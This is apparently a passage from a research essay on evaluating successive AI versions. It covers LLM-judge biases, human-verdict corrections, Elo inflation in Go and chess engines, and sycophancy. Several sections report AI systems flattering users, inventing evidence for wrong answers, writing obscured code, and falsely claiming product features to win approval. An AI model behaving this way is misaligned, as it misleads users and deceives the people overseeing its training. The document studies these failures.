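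Judges can disagree about which of several closely matched systems writes best. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers marked Korean essays. All three gave every AI model a higher average mark than the students, but they ranked the models differently. They agreed less about natural phrasing and creativity than about the total mark. The panel could have confirmed a large improvement, but probably not a small one.

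In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 advertising professionals to compare short campaign ideas from 16 models. After 11,012 comparisons, the best model was estimated to beat the worst only 61 percent of the time, even though the worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was much older than most of the others. If the professionals sided with the majority as often as Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts did, the majority would have preferred the best model about 67 percent of the time. A single bootstrapping step is likely to produce a much smaller gain than the difference between these two models. LLM judges' rankings correlated only weakly with the professionals'.

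Disagreement among people doesn't explain all of the judges' errors. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one language model could convey a criterion to another. One model labelled texts according to a written instruction, and the other saw only the labelled texts and tried to reconstruct the instruction. This worked well for criteria such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, but poorly for ones such as "comic voice". The trend across models suggested that larger ones would not solve the problem. Yet people agreed moderately or strongly on 76 percent of the criteria that the models had trouble with.

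*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two LLM judges agreed with experts more than untrained crowd workers did on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries. On fluency, both the judges and the crowd workers agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. But the researchers could predict the experts' fluency marks fairly well from the judges' internal activity, so the judges had information that their marks didn't reflect. These findings may not apply to stories, which, unlike summaries, have no source to check them against.

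### Order, length, formatting and a taste for AI text

Bias caused by the order of the texts is the easiest to detect. Chen and colleagues showed each pair of creative texts in both orders and counted how often the judge's preference changed with the order. It changed on 78.7 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 46.0 percent for GPT-5.2 and 10.6 percent for Kimi-K2.6.

Averaging the two verdicts, as Xu and colleagues did, removes this bias. If the judge gives probabilities, the corrected one is

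p′ = ½ × (probability for A when A comes first + probability for A when A comes second)

When a judge makes a plain choice between two texts and reverses its verdict after their order is swapped, the pair counts as a tie. This corrects for order bias but leaves no verdict on which text is better. GPT-5.2 gave a usable verdict on 54 percent of pairs, and its overall accuracy implies that it was right on about 55 percent of those. Kimi-K2.6 had little order bias and gave a usable verdict on nearly 90 percent of pairs, but it was right on only about 57 percent of those, which is little better than chance.

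Length is harder to correct for, because a longer text may really be better. In the pairs Fein and colleagues originally collected, the story with more upvotes was the longer one 65 percent of the time. A judge they trained on unbalanced pairs learned to choose the longer story in most cases, so they removed pairs until the winner was as likely to be shorter as longer.

A developer can instead estimate the effect of length and subtract it. Let d be the amount by which the new system's text is longer, in standard deviations. The developer fits

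ln(odds that the new system wins) = β + γd

and reports the win rate at d = 0, which is 1/(1 + e^−β). Suppose the new texts are typically one standard deviation longer, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3. The new system wins about 60 percent of such pairs, but the adjusted win rate is 52.5 percent. The pairs have to vary in length for this to work, or the developer can't separate γ from β.

Adjusting for length can also remove real improvements, because length alone doesn't show whether the extra text is useful. If the new system's advice to the nurse is longer because it explains the £4,000 repayment, the extra length is part of the improvement. By contrast, Chen and colleagues describe a chemistry report of about 12,000 tokens that had only a few sentences on the user's main question. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while people scored it 5.87.

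Formatting causes a similar problem, since headings and bullet points can make advice easier to use or just make it look thorough. Experts in OpenAI's GDPval study praised Claude's layout, so the problem affects human judges as well as LLM judges. A developer can measure the effect of formatting by converting both texts to plain paragraphs and having the judge compare them again. If the new version wins 58 percent of comparisons with formatting and 51 percent without, most of its lead comes from formatting. People can then decide whether the formatting is useful.

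LLM judges may also prefer AI-written text in general. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people and one open model mark 100 stories by people and 100 by AI models, without telling them who wrote each one. The model gave the AI stories higher average marks on all 11 qualities. People gave them significantly higher marks on only two, authenticity and elaboration. For value, the model's averages were 5.00 for AI stories and 4.65 for human ones. People's averages were 3.08 and 2.90, a difference that could be due to chance.

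On the human-written stories, the rank correlation between the judge's marks and people's was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, and was 0.01 for surprise. The judge also gave every AI story full marks on six qualities, including originality and creativity. Those AI stories came from five companies' models, so the judge's marks couldn't have ranked the models on these qualities, let alone two versions of one model.

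Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but favouring all AI text is different from favouring one's own family of models. To measure how much a judge favours its own family, researchers need judges from at least two families and human verdicts on the same pairs of texts. If people pick family A's stories over family B's half the time, and A's judge picks them 60 percent of the time, A's judge has a bias of 10 percentage points towards its own family.

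This bias matters less in iterated amplification than on a public leaderboard, because the old and new versions usually belong to the same family and both benefit. A general preference for AI text may be more harmful. If a new version learned to write more like a good human novelist, a judge with that preference could mistake the improvement for a decline.

### Juries of models

A panel of different models can cancel out some individual biases. The simplest method gives every judge an equal vote, but some judges are much less reliable than others. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate the judges' reliability and the texts' strengths together. They add a number σₖ for each judge k to the Bradley–Terry model:

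P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the strengths of the two texts, and a judge with a smaller σₖ responds more sharply to a difference between them. If one text is stronger by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers it 88 percent of the time, and a judge with σ = 2 prefers it 62 percent of the time. Fitting the strengths and the values of σ to all the judgments together gives more consistent judges more influence. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, this method ranked texts better than simple averaging did, and judges with lower σ also made fewer circular choices.

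The method needs no human verdicts, which saves the expense of collecting them, but it can't correct a bias that most of the judges share. If most of the panel consistently prefers longer texts, their verdicts will fit a single scale well and look reliable, so the one judge that ignores length will look noisy and get less weight.

In WritingPreferenceBench, for example, 13 of the 14 LLM judges disagreed with the annotators about which text was better in more than half of the pairs of English scripts. A jury of these models would probably have done the same, and agreement among the judges would not have revealed the shared error. There were only about two dozen such pairs, and the Chinese scripts show no such pattern, so this may be a quirk of the sample.

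### Correcting machine judgments with a human sample

A small set of human verdicts can reveal a bias that the models share. A developer first has an LLM judge compare the new and old versions on many prompts. People then judge a small random sample of prompts, and the LLM judge compares the same texts. Let F be the new version's win rate according to the LLM judge on the large set, and F₀ its win rate according to the LLM judge on the small sample. If H is the win rate that people give it on the small sample, the corrected win rate is

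F + (H − F₀)

The term in brackets estimates the judge's bias and removes it. If the large set has N prompts, the small sample has n, and the judge disagrees with people on a share D of the small sample, the standard error is

√[F(1 − F)/N + (D − (H − F₀)²)/n]

Suppose the LLM judge prefers the new version on 60 percent of 10,000 prompts. On 400 other prompts, the judge prefers the new version 61 percent of the time and people prefer it 54 percent of the time. The corrected win rate is 60 + (54 − 61) = 53 percent. If the judge and the people disagree on 27 percent of those 400 prompts, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 48 to 58 percent. Because that interval includes 50 percent, the judge's 60 percent is not enough to justify accepting the new version.

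The 400 human verdicts alone would have given 54 percent, with a slightly narrower interval. The 10,000 machine judgments added nothing, because a judge that agrees with people 73 percent of the time makes too many errors. At 90 percent agreement, the interval would shrink from about 5 points either way to about 3.

The developer can get more from a weak judge by giving its verdicts less weight:

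H + w × (F − F₀)

With w = 1, this formula is the same as the earlier one, and with w = 0 it uses only the human verdicts. If the large set is much bigger than the sample, the best w is close to the correlation r between the judge's choices and people's, and the number of human verdicts needed falls by a fraction r². When both versions win about half the time, r is roughly 2a − 1, where a is now the share of pairs on which the judge and people agree. At 73 percent agreement, r is 0.46, and 400 human verdicts combined with the judge's choices give as precise an estimate as about 510 human verdicts alone.

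Disagreement among people limits how much a machine judge can reduce the number of human comparisons needed. If a single expert shares the majority view only 82 percent of the time, even a judge that always finds the majority view will agree with that expert on only 82 percent of pairs. With such a judge, each human verdict provides as much information as about 1.7 verdicts without one. Detecting a true win rate of 52 percent would take 4,900 human comparisons without a machine judge, about 2,900 with that ideal judge, and about 3,900 with one that agrees with people 73 percent of the time.

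The sample that humans judge also has to come from the two versions under test. A new version may have learned to write in a way that the judge overrates, so the correction from the previous step may be too small. A developer who uses this method to decide whether to accept a new version therefore needs new human verdicts at every step.

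## Whether people recognise the better adviser

People who ask for advice are often badly placed to judge it, though they are the obvious choice to give those verdicts. A reader can compare two stories using only what is on the page, but the nurse is asking about retraining because she doesn't know how easily career changers find programming jobs, so she can't tell which of two confident answers has the facts right. After months of night shifts, she may also want to hear that leaving is sensible, and an adviser who tells her so will seem perceptive. If the advice is bad, she may find out long after she has rated it, or never.

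Users who hope for a particular answer add judge bias to the comparison as well as noise. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for being too flattering, although the update had done well with users in testing.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. Developers test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model before launch. The training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

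The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). It is uncertain how much each change contributed.

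The combined model did well in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and measuring their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the model. These users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it.

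OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to launch. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

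Unlike most tests of advice, the A/B test used real people with real questions. But thumbs-up ratings were part of both the training reward and the test, as clicks were for AdLlama, so a model that had learned to earn them by agreeing with people would score well on both.

A direct test of sycophancy could have caught the fault. For example, a developer can describe a dispute to the model twice, once from each side. If the model assures both people that they did nothing wrong, it is probably telling them what they want to hear. The developer can count how often this happens without deciding who was right. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used such paired descriptions to compare four versions of a chatbot.

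The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' judgement. That is persuasive in this case, but one failure doesn't show how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. A developer could treat such unease as a reason to delay a launch until someone has worked out what might be wrong and tested for it.

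OpenAI changed its review process so that problems with behaviour, including deception and unreliability, can now block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

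### How people rate flattering advice

OpenAI withdrew the update too quickly for anyone to learn much about its effect on people's decisions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied that effect in experiments published in *Science*. They first gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts about personal and social situations. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that the writer of each of these posts had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them.

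Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined they had written one of four such posts, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether people believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that took one side or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the adviser approved of their behaviour.

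| Question | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In disputes where outsiders thought they were at fault, people gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise. The gap in quality ratings in the live chat corresponds to a win rate of about 59 percent, by a rough calculation from its confidence interval. A new version that won that often would pass AlphaGo Zero's gate more than nine times in ten.

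Participants also found the two kinds of adviser equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. One reason may be that the models rarely said outright that the user was right. When a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, one model called this "unconventional" and credited the user with a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

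The live chat is weaker evidence than the imagined disputes for the claim that people prefer worse advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the study's preprint that they told the disapproving chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of those users were probably in the right, and being less willing to apologise may have been good for them. None of the experiments included a neutral adviser, so part of the preference could be a dislike of being scolded.

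In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly about a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the affirming one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral one did. So when flattery is compared with neutrality, there is stronger evidence that people prefer it than that it does harm.

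A developer may reduce the bias by asking people only about practical help, rather than which adviser they liked. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people rated either the affirming or the neutral chatbot on several kinds of support. The affirming one scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for recognising their strengths, but only 0.07 higher for practical advice and new perspectives, a difference that could easily be chance.

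Ratings can also stay about the same when accuracy falls sharply. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, an "objective" version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two versions told to be moderately or extremely sycophantic. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent and the extreme version 8.7 percent. In studies of policy discussions and email writing, users found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the baseline and the extreme version about the same. Each study had only around 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference. Even so, a developer who replaced the baseline with the extreme version would have seen no clear drop in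 ratings.

### When approval is the training target

In these experiments, researchers told the adviser how to behave. But a system trained on people's approval can learn for itself which errors they miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with models that are now very old. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and gave an argument for each answer, and another wrote short programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model using feedback from a separate model that imitated human judgments. They rewarded the programming model for code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

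After the models were trained, people approved of more of their work, by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 for programs, although the work was barely more often correct. With one of the two reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent, and their overall error rate in judging answers rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance. The share of faulty programs that people accepted rose by 18 points. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common errors that people look for.

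People with more time would probably have done better, but the result still shows that human judges, like LLM judges, need rechecking at every step.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, have since found a similar effect in advice. They trained small models to advise shoppers played by a larger model. The adviser could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase didn't meet their stated need scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who needed an 8K television and paid £1,000 for one when the cheapest cost £800 would score 0.8.

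When the shopper rated the adviser straight after the conversation, training steadily raised the ratings, but the average score fell below zero, meaning that shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the adviser claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. In debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, rewards rose while correct answers became rarer, which suggests that larger and newer models can exploit a judge in the same way.

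### Persuasion

An adviser can also win a comparison by arguing better for its recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, people gave their view on a British policy question before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, an AI system raised about three times as much extra money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

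The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

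Suppose the old adviser gives the nurse three sound reasons to stay, and the new one gives her twelve reasons to leave, four of them false. On this evidence, she would probably find the new adviser more convincing and informative. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test that choice, since each listener talked to one persuader at a time and the AI systems were mostly asked to change minds about politics. The AI systems' advantage was larger among listeners who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 for those who knew more). People know more about their own lives than about most policies, but they usually ask for advice on things they know little about.

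A developer can remove much of the advantage of writing more by limiting both versions to the same number of words, as Kenton and colleagues did with their critic, though this may penalise useful detail. The developer can also have someone check the factual claims and show the user both answers with the false ones marked.

### What the user knows best

There is still a good case for trusting users. Advice should serve the aims of the person who asks for it, and that person usually knows those aims better than any expert. The nurse knows how tired she is and how much she would mind being poor for a year. A careers coach who values a steady income may mark down advice that suits her well. If a developer overrules users whenever experts disagree with them, the system will come to reflect the experts' priorities, which experts have often mistaken for other people's interests.

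People also want different things from an adviser. OpenAI said in its first statement that no single personality can suit 500 million weekly users, and promised them more control over how ChatGPT behaves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what people wrote online about ChatGPT's flattery. Some felt misled, and lost confidence in their work when they realised the praise was empty. Others said being validated had improved their mental health. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic of the *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right human comparison depends on whether people are using the system as an adviser, an editor or something else. A user who wanted comfort and got it isn't necessarily wrong to rate the conversation highly.

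Under this defence, users have authority over their aims, but not over the facts. The nurse can decide that a year of poverty is worth it, but her preference doesn't change whether she owes £4,000. Liang and colleagues' shoppers said what they needed and bought something else, so they did badly by their own standards, and correcting for such errors isn't paternalistic. The Reddit disputes are harder, because strangers' opinion that someone should apologise is partly a moral judgment, which the user may reasonably reject.

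A developer could therefore have users judge whether each adviser understood what they wanted and respected their priorities, and have other people check the facts and the reasoning. This division is imperfect because an adviser can influence what people want. Ibrahim and colleagues found that, over three weeks of regular conversations, people with the affirming chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Few users would have chosen that effect, though the difference was small and the measure exploratory.

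### Later ratings, outside judges and known answers

Asking people to rate advice later should help if they know by then how it worked. Liang and colleagues tested this by letting the simulated shopper learn whether the product met the need before rating the adviser. Training then raised both the ratings and the shoppers' scores. In a study with real people, those who used the resulting adviser also made better purchases and were more satisfied. The method can work even when a model only simulates the outcome, as long as that model isn't given what the adviser said, because the adviser then gains nothing by exaggerating.

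A shopping simulation can look up whether a television has an 8K screen. No table shows whether the nurse would find a job, so a simulation of her next year would depend on the model's assumptions about careers. If those assumptions left out that employers can enforce repayment clauses, the simulation would omit the bill.

Waiting for real events avoids that problem and gives the effect of persuasion time to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people don't always learn with time that advice was wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found that most of the people it identified as having acted on false beliefs encouraged by the model still held those beliefs. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the model regretted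 it at once, often because the other person reacted badly. The researchers found those cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so the cases can't show how common regret is, but the contrast suggests that a late rating helps most when the result is hard to miss.

People in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study rated the affirming chatbot as more helpful throughout, so experience with a flatterer didn't remove the bias. But they rated each conversation as soon as it ended, so we don't know what they would have thought of the advice a month later. Later opinions are distorted in other ways. In the well-being trial, people credited advice they had followed even if it was about hobbies, so it would be safer to ask the nurse whether her employer sent a bill than whether the advice was good.

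Outside judges can give a verdict immediately and have no stake in the answer, which is why Cheng and colleagues used strangers' judgments as their standard. But people who only imagined being in a dispute also rated the approving reply more highly, so a developer shouldn't ask outside judges to put themselves in the user's place. It is probably better to show the judges both sides of the dispute and ask what each person should do. The judges may still lack the knowledge to spot an error. They may also be easily persuaded, as Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners were, even though those listeners had no special stake in most of the policies they discussed.

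The most direct way to check any of these judges is to test them on questions that experts such as lawyers or pharmacists can settle. The developer would collect wrong answers from the old and new versions and measure how often the judges accept each version's mistakes. With about 70 wrong answers from each version, the developer could reliably detect a jump as large as the one Wen and colleagues found, from 41 to 65 percent. Detecting a rise of five points would take about 1,500 from each, so the check works well only when judges are badly misled.

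Experts can't settle some questions, such as whether a nurse should leave nursing. The developer can write each of these questions in two forms, with the same facts and priorities but with the nurse hoping for a different answer in each. A good adviser might change its tone but should have little reason to change its recommendation. If the new system changes its recommendation more often than the old one and users still prefer it, their preference is weak evidence that its advice has improved.

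## Whether small confirmed gains add up

All these checks apply to a single step, but iterated amplification takes many. Suppose version 1 beat the original, version 2 beat version 1, and so on up to version 10, but nobody has compared version 10 with the original directly. Even if no versions beat one another in a circle, this chain of passed tests can exaggerate progress or suggest progress where there was none.

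### Candidates that pass by luck

If a test has a 5 percent false positive rate, one in twenty candidates that are no better than the current version will pass it. A developer who tries 20 such candidates will accept at least one of them 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The rarer real improvements are, the larger the share of promotions that are false. Suppose one candidate in ten is a real improvement, and the test passes 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 80 real improvements pass, along with 45 candidates that are no better, so more than a third of the promotions are false. If only one candidate in fifty is a real improvement, three quarters of the promotions are false.

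A false pass rarely does much harm in itself. With 400 comparisons, a candidate needs 217 wins to pass a test with a 5 percent error rate, and a candidate whose true win rate is 48 percent passes less than 1 percent of the time. Noise alone is therefore more likely to leave the system no better after a chain of steps than to make it worse, though the developer's records will still show a growing list of confirmed improvements.

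### Winners look better than they are

Each measured gain is also likely to be too large, because a developer promotes the candidates that did well in the test, some of which did well by luck. Suppose ten candidates are exactly as good as the current version, and each goes through 400 comparisons against it. Each measured win rate has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The highest of ten such results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value of 50 percent, so the top scorer should show a win rate of about 53.8 percent.

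The best of ten candidates can appear to lead the current version by 26 or 27 Elo points even when none of them is better. If the developer promotes the best of ten in every round and no candidate improves, the recorded leads add up to about 265 points after ten rounds. With a real lead of that size, version 10 would beat the original 82 percent of the time, but in direct comparisons it would win only half.

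The gate exaggerates real gains in the same way. If a candidate with a true win rate of 52 percent passes AlphaGo Zero's gate, it will on average have won 56.3 percent of its games in that match. Its recorded lead will be about 44 Elo points, although its real lead is 14.

### Leela Zero's rating

The clearest published evidence of this inflation comes from Leela Zero, an open-source program that volunteers trained using AlphaGo Zero's method. Its developers rated each new network by taking the previous best network's rating and adding the new network's lead over it. In 2018, chut asked other Go players in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* why the program had reached 12,000 points when a version of AlphaGo had only 4,700.

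Another member of the forum, Uberdude, answered with results against Elf, an outside program that stayed the same throughout.

| Date | Leela Zero's rating | Elf's win rate against it | Elf's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 468 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 236 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 146 |

Between May and July, Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,114 points, but it gained only 232 points against Elf. Uberdude concluded that the rating overstated progress by a factor of about five. The August result, which Uberdude added later, gives nearly the same ratio.

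Members of the forum disagreed about the cause. One blamed mainly luck in the promotion matches. Another, Bill Spight, thought successive versions had improved at certain things but shared weaknesses that Elf could exploit. Luck alone could explain the whole gap between recorded and real gains. Leela Zero promoted just under 30 networks between May and July. Their recorded gains averaged 38 points, but their real gains against Elf averaged about 8. A network 8 points stronger than its predecessor wins 51 percent of their games, and networks of that strength that pass a promotion match like AlphaGo Zero's record an average lead of about 43 points.

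Matches between distant versions of Leela Zero would help distinguish between the two explanations. If luck was the cause, the July network should have beaten the May network by only about 230 points. If the versions shared weaknesses, the July network could have won by much more while still doing poorly against Elf.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), including Leela Zero's creator, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, also report in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* that the program's rating was inflated. They add that matches against fixed opponents and much older networks confirmed that it was improving. The chain of tests therefore correctly showed progress but greatly overstated the amount.

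Morandin and colleagues found that confirmed gains did not add up in their experiments on a small 7×7 board. Every round of training produced at least one network that clearly beat the previous best, even after the program's style of play had stopped changing. But when they matched networks from rounds further apart, they found circles, in which a later network lost to an earlier one despite the chain of wins between them. They think this problem is specific to such a small board, but testing each network against the previous best did not detect it.

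Chess programmers have found milder inflation. Marco Costalba, in *Stockfish - single evasion extensions*, wrote that when Stockfish's developers tested a series of changes together, the gain was about half the sum of the individual gains. Another programmer, Hyatt, described a change worth 30 points against the previous version but only 5 against a range of other programs. Costalba, in *Stockfish question*, replied that this was "a feature", because a developer needs to tell good changes from bad ones reliably, which is a different goal from accurate ratings. This is a fair defence of testing against the previous version, but not of adding up the measured gains.

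### A bias that every step shares

Retesting a version reduces the effect of luck on the result, but not the effect of the judge's bias. Suppose each step adds only surface appeal, such as a more confident tone, and the usual judge prefers each new version to the previous one 55 percent of the time, which is odds of 11 to 9. If the odds multiply, after ten steps they are (11/9)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to one. The judge would then prefer the tenth version to the original 88 percent of the time, although the quality hasn't changed.

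A direct match between the original and the tenth version won't reveal the problem if the same judge decides it, because that judge does prefer the tenth. Quality could even decline. If each step adds 45 Elo points of surface appeal but removes 10 points of quality, the judge sees a gain of 35 points each time. After ten steps, quality has fallen by 100 points, so an unbiased judge would prefer the original 64 percent of the time.

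The answers of the self-rewarding models that Yuan and colleagues trained more than doubled in length over two rounds, and the judge preferred each version to the last. Some of that gain may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers. To find out how much of such a gain is real, a developer needs a judge with different biases, or measurements that don't depend on a judge.

### Second tests and fresh prompts

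To guard against lucky passes, Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* says that four or five tries at one idea is generally the limit, and recommends that most changes pass two tests in a row. If each test uses new games and has a 5 percent chance of passing a useless change, that change has a 1 in 400 chance of passing both. Over five tries, its chance of getting through is about 1 percent, compared with 23 percent if one test is enough.

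The second test makes it easier to miss real improvements. A candidate with an 80 percent chance of passing each test has only a 64 percent chance of passing both, so the developer may want a larger sample in each. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) reserved this kind of check for the most important decisions. A larger network had to pass two matches before it replaced a smaller one, but routine updates went into use without a match.

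A second sample also corrects the estimate of the gain. If the developer retests the top scorer among the ten equal candidates on 400 new prompts, its expected win rate is 50 percent again. The developer should use the first result only to choose the candidate and record the second as the size of the step.

The prompts in the second sample have to be new. Stockfish's test games start from a fixed collection of openings, and according to the same FAQ, changes that happen to suit that collection are more likely to pass. Their gains can then shrink when games start from other openings. Similarly, if every candidate version of a writing system answers the same 400 prompts, the developer could gradually select versions that are good at those prompts in particular, even if none of them appeared in training.

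### Matches against older versions

A regression test compares the current version with a much older one, so it measures the total effect of many steps. According to *Quick question*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, Stockfish's developers test individual changes against the latest development version but measure progress against the last full release. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, was up to 46 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 17 and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost.

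The developers run these tests mainly to measure how much the program has improved, since they trust the tests on individual changes to catch mistakes. The FAQ says that the measured improvement is typically less than the sum of the estimated gains. It adds that developers can avoid this discrepancy by counting the changes that failed as well as those that passed, because the estimates from individual tests are unbiased only when both are included.

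*Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025), a forum thread, quotes a regression test that measured a gain of 44.8 points over Stockfish 17, with a margin of error of 1.3 points. Comparing texts with a margin that narrow would take about 270,000 independent comparisons without ties. A developer who only wants to know whether ten steps added up can accept a much wider margin, because the total gain should be large.

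An anchor becomes less useful as systems improve. When a version already beats the anchor 95 percent of the time, another 35-point gain raises its win rate only to 95.9 percent. Detecting that change takes about 9,000 comparisons for each version, compared with 1,600 if the earlier version was level with the anchor. NextChessMove, an independent site, plays 20,000 games between each Stockfish build and a fixed older release (*Dev Builds » 20260131-1146*, 2026). The site has since replaced Stockfish 14 with Stockfish 15 as the opponent. When developers replace an anchor, they should test some versions against both the old one and the new one to link the two sets of results.

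Even a good set of anchors doesn't make ratings exact. Braun measured a chess program against Stockfish 13 at several strengths. With 100 searches per move, the program's rating was 2,328 against one setting and 2,456 against a stronger one, and the margins of error don't overlap. Braun relied on the opponent that gave the most even match. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that ratings also depend on which other systems are in the pool, even with a fixed anchor. Reporting the direct win rate against each anchor alongside any rating is safer.

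For writing and advice, an anchor should be a system that people can still run, because the developer needs to compare answers to fresh prompts and saved answers only cover old ones. If an old system is about to become unavailable, the developer could first have it answer a large set of prompts and save most of them for later tests.

### Keeping old versions in play

A developer can also test against old versions continuously. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) did this for a Go program that trained for about five months. The latest version kept playing against sampled past versions. For each old version, they averaged the latest version's last ten results, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then added up the averages.

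Matches against older versions can expose a program that beats its recent predecessors but loses to an older style, a weakness that *ShuttleArena* (2026) describes in programs that play simulated badminton. In Liu and Wang's matches, the program's total score against its saved versions rose in nearly a straight line, which they interpret as steady improvement. But the total, as they describe it, also rises whenever they save another version. A program that had stopped improving would win about half its games against each new saved copy, adding half a point every time. Dividing the total by the number of saved versions would avoid this.

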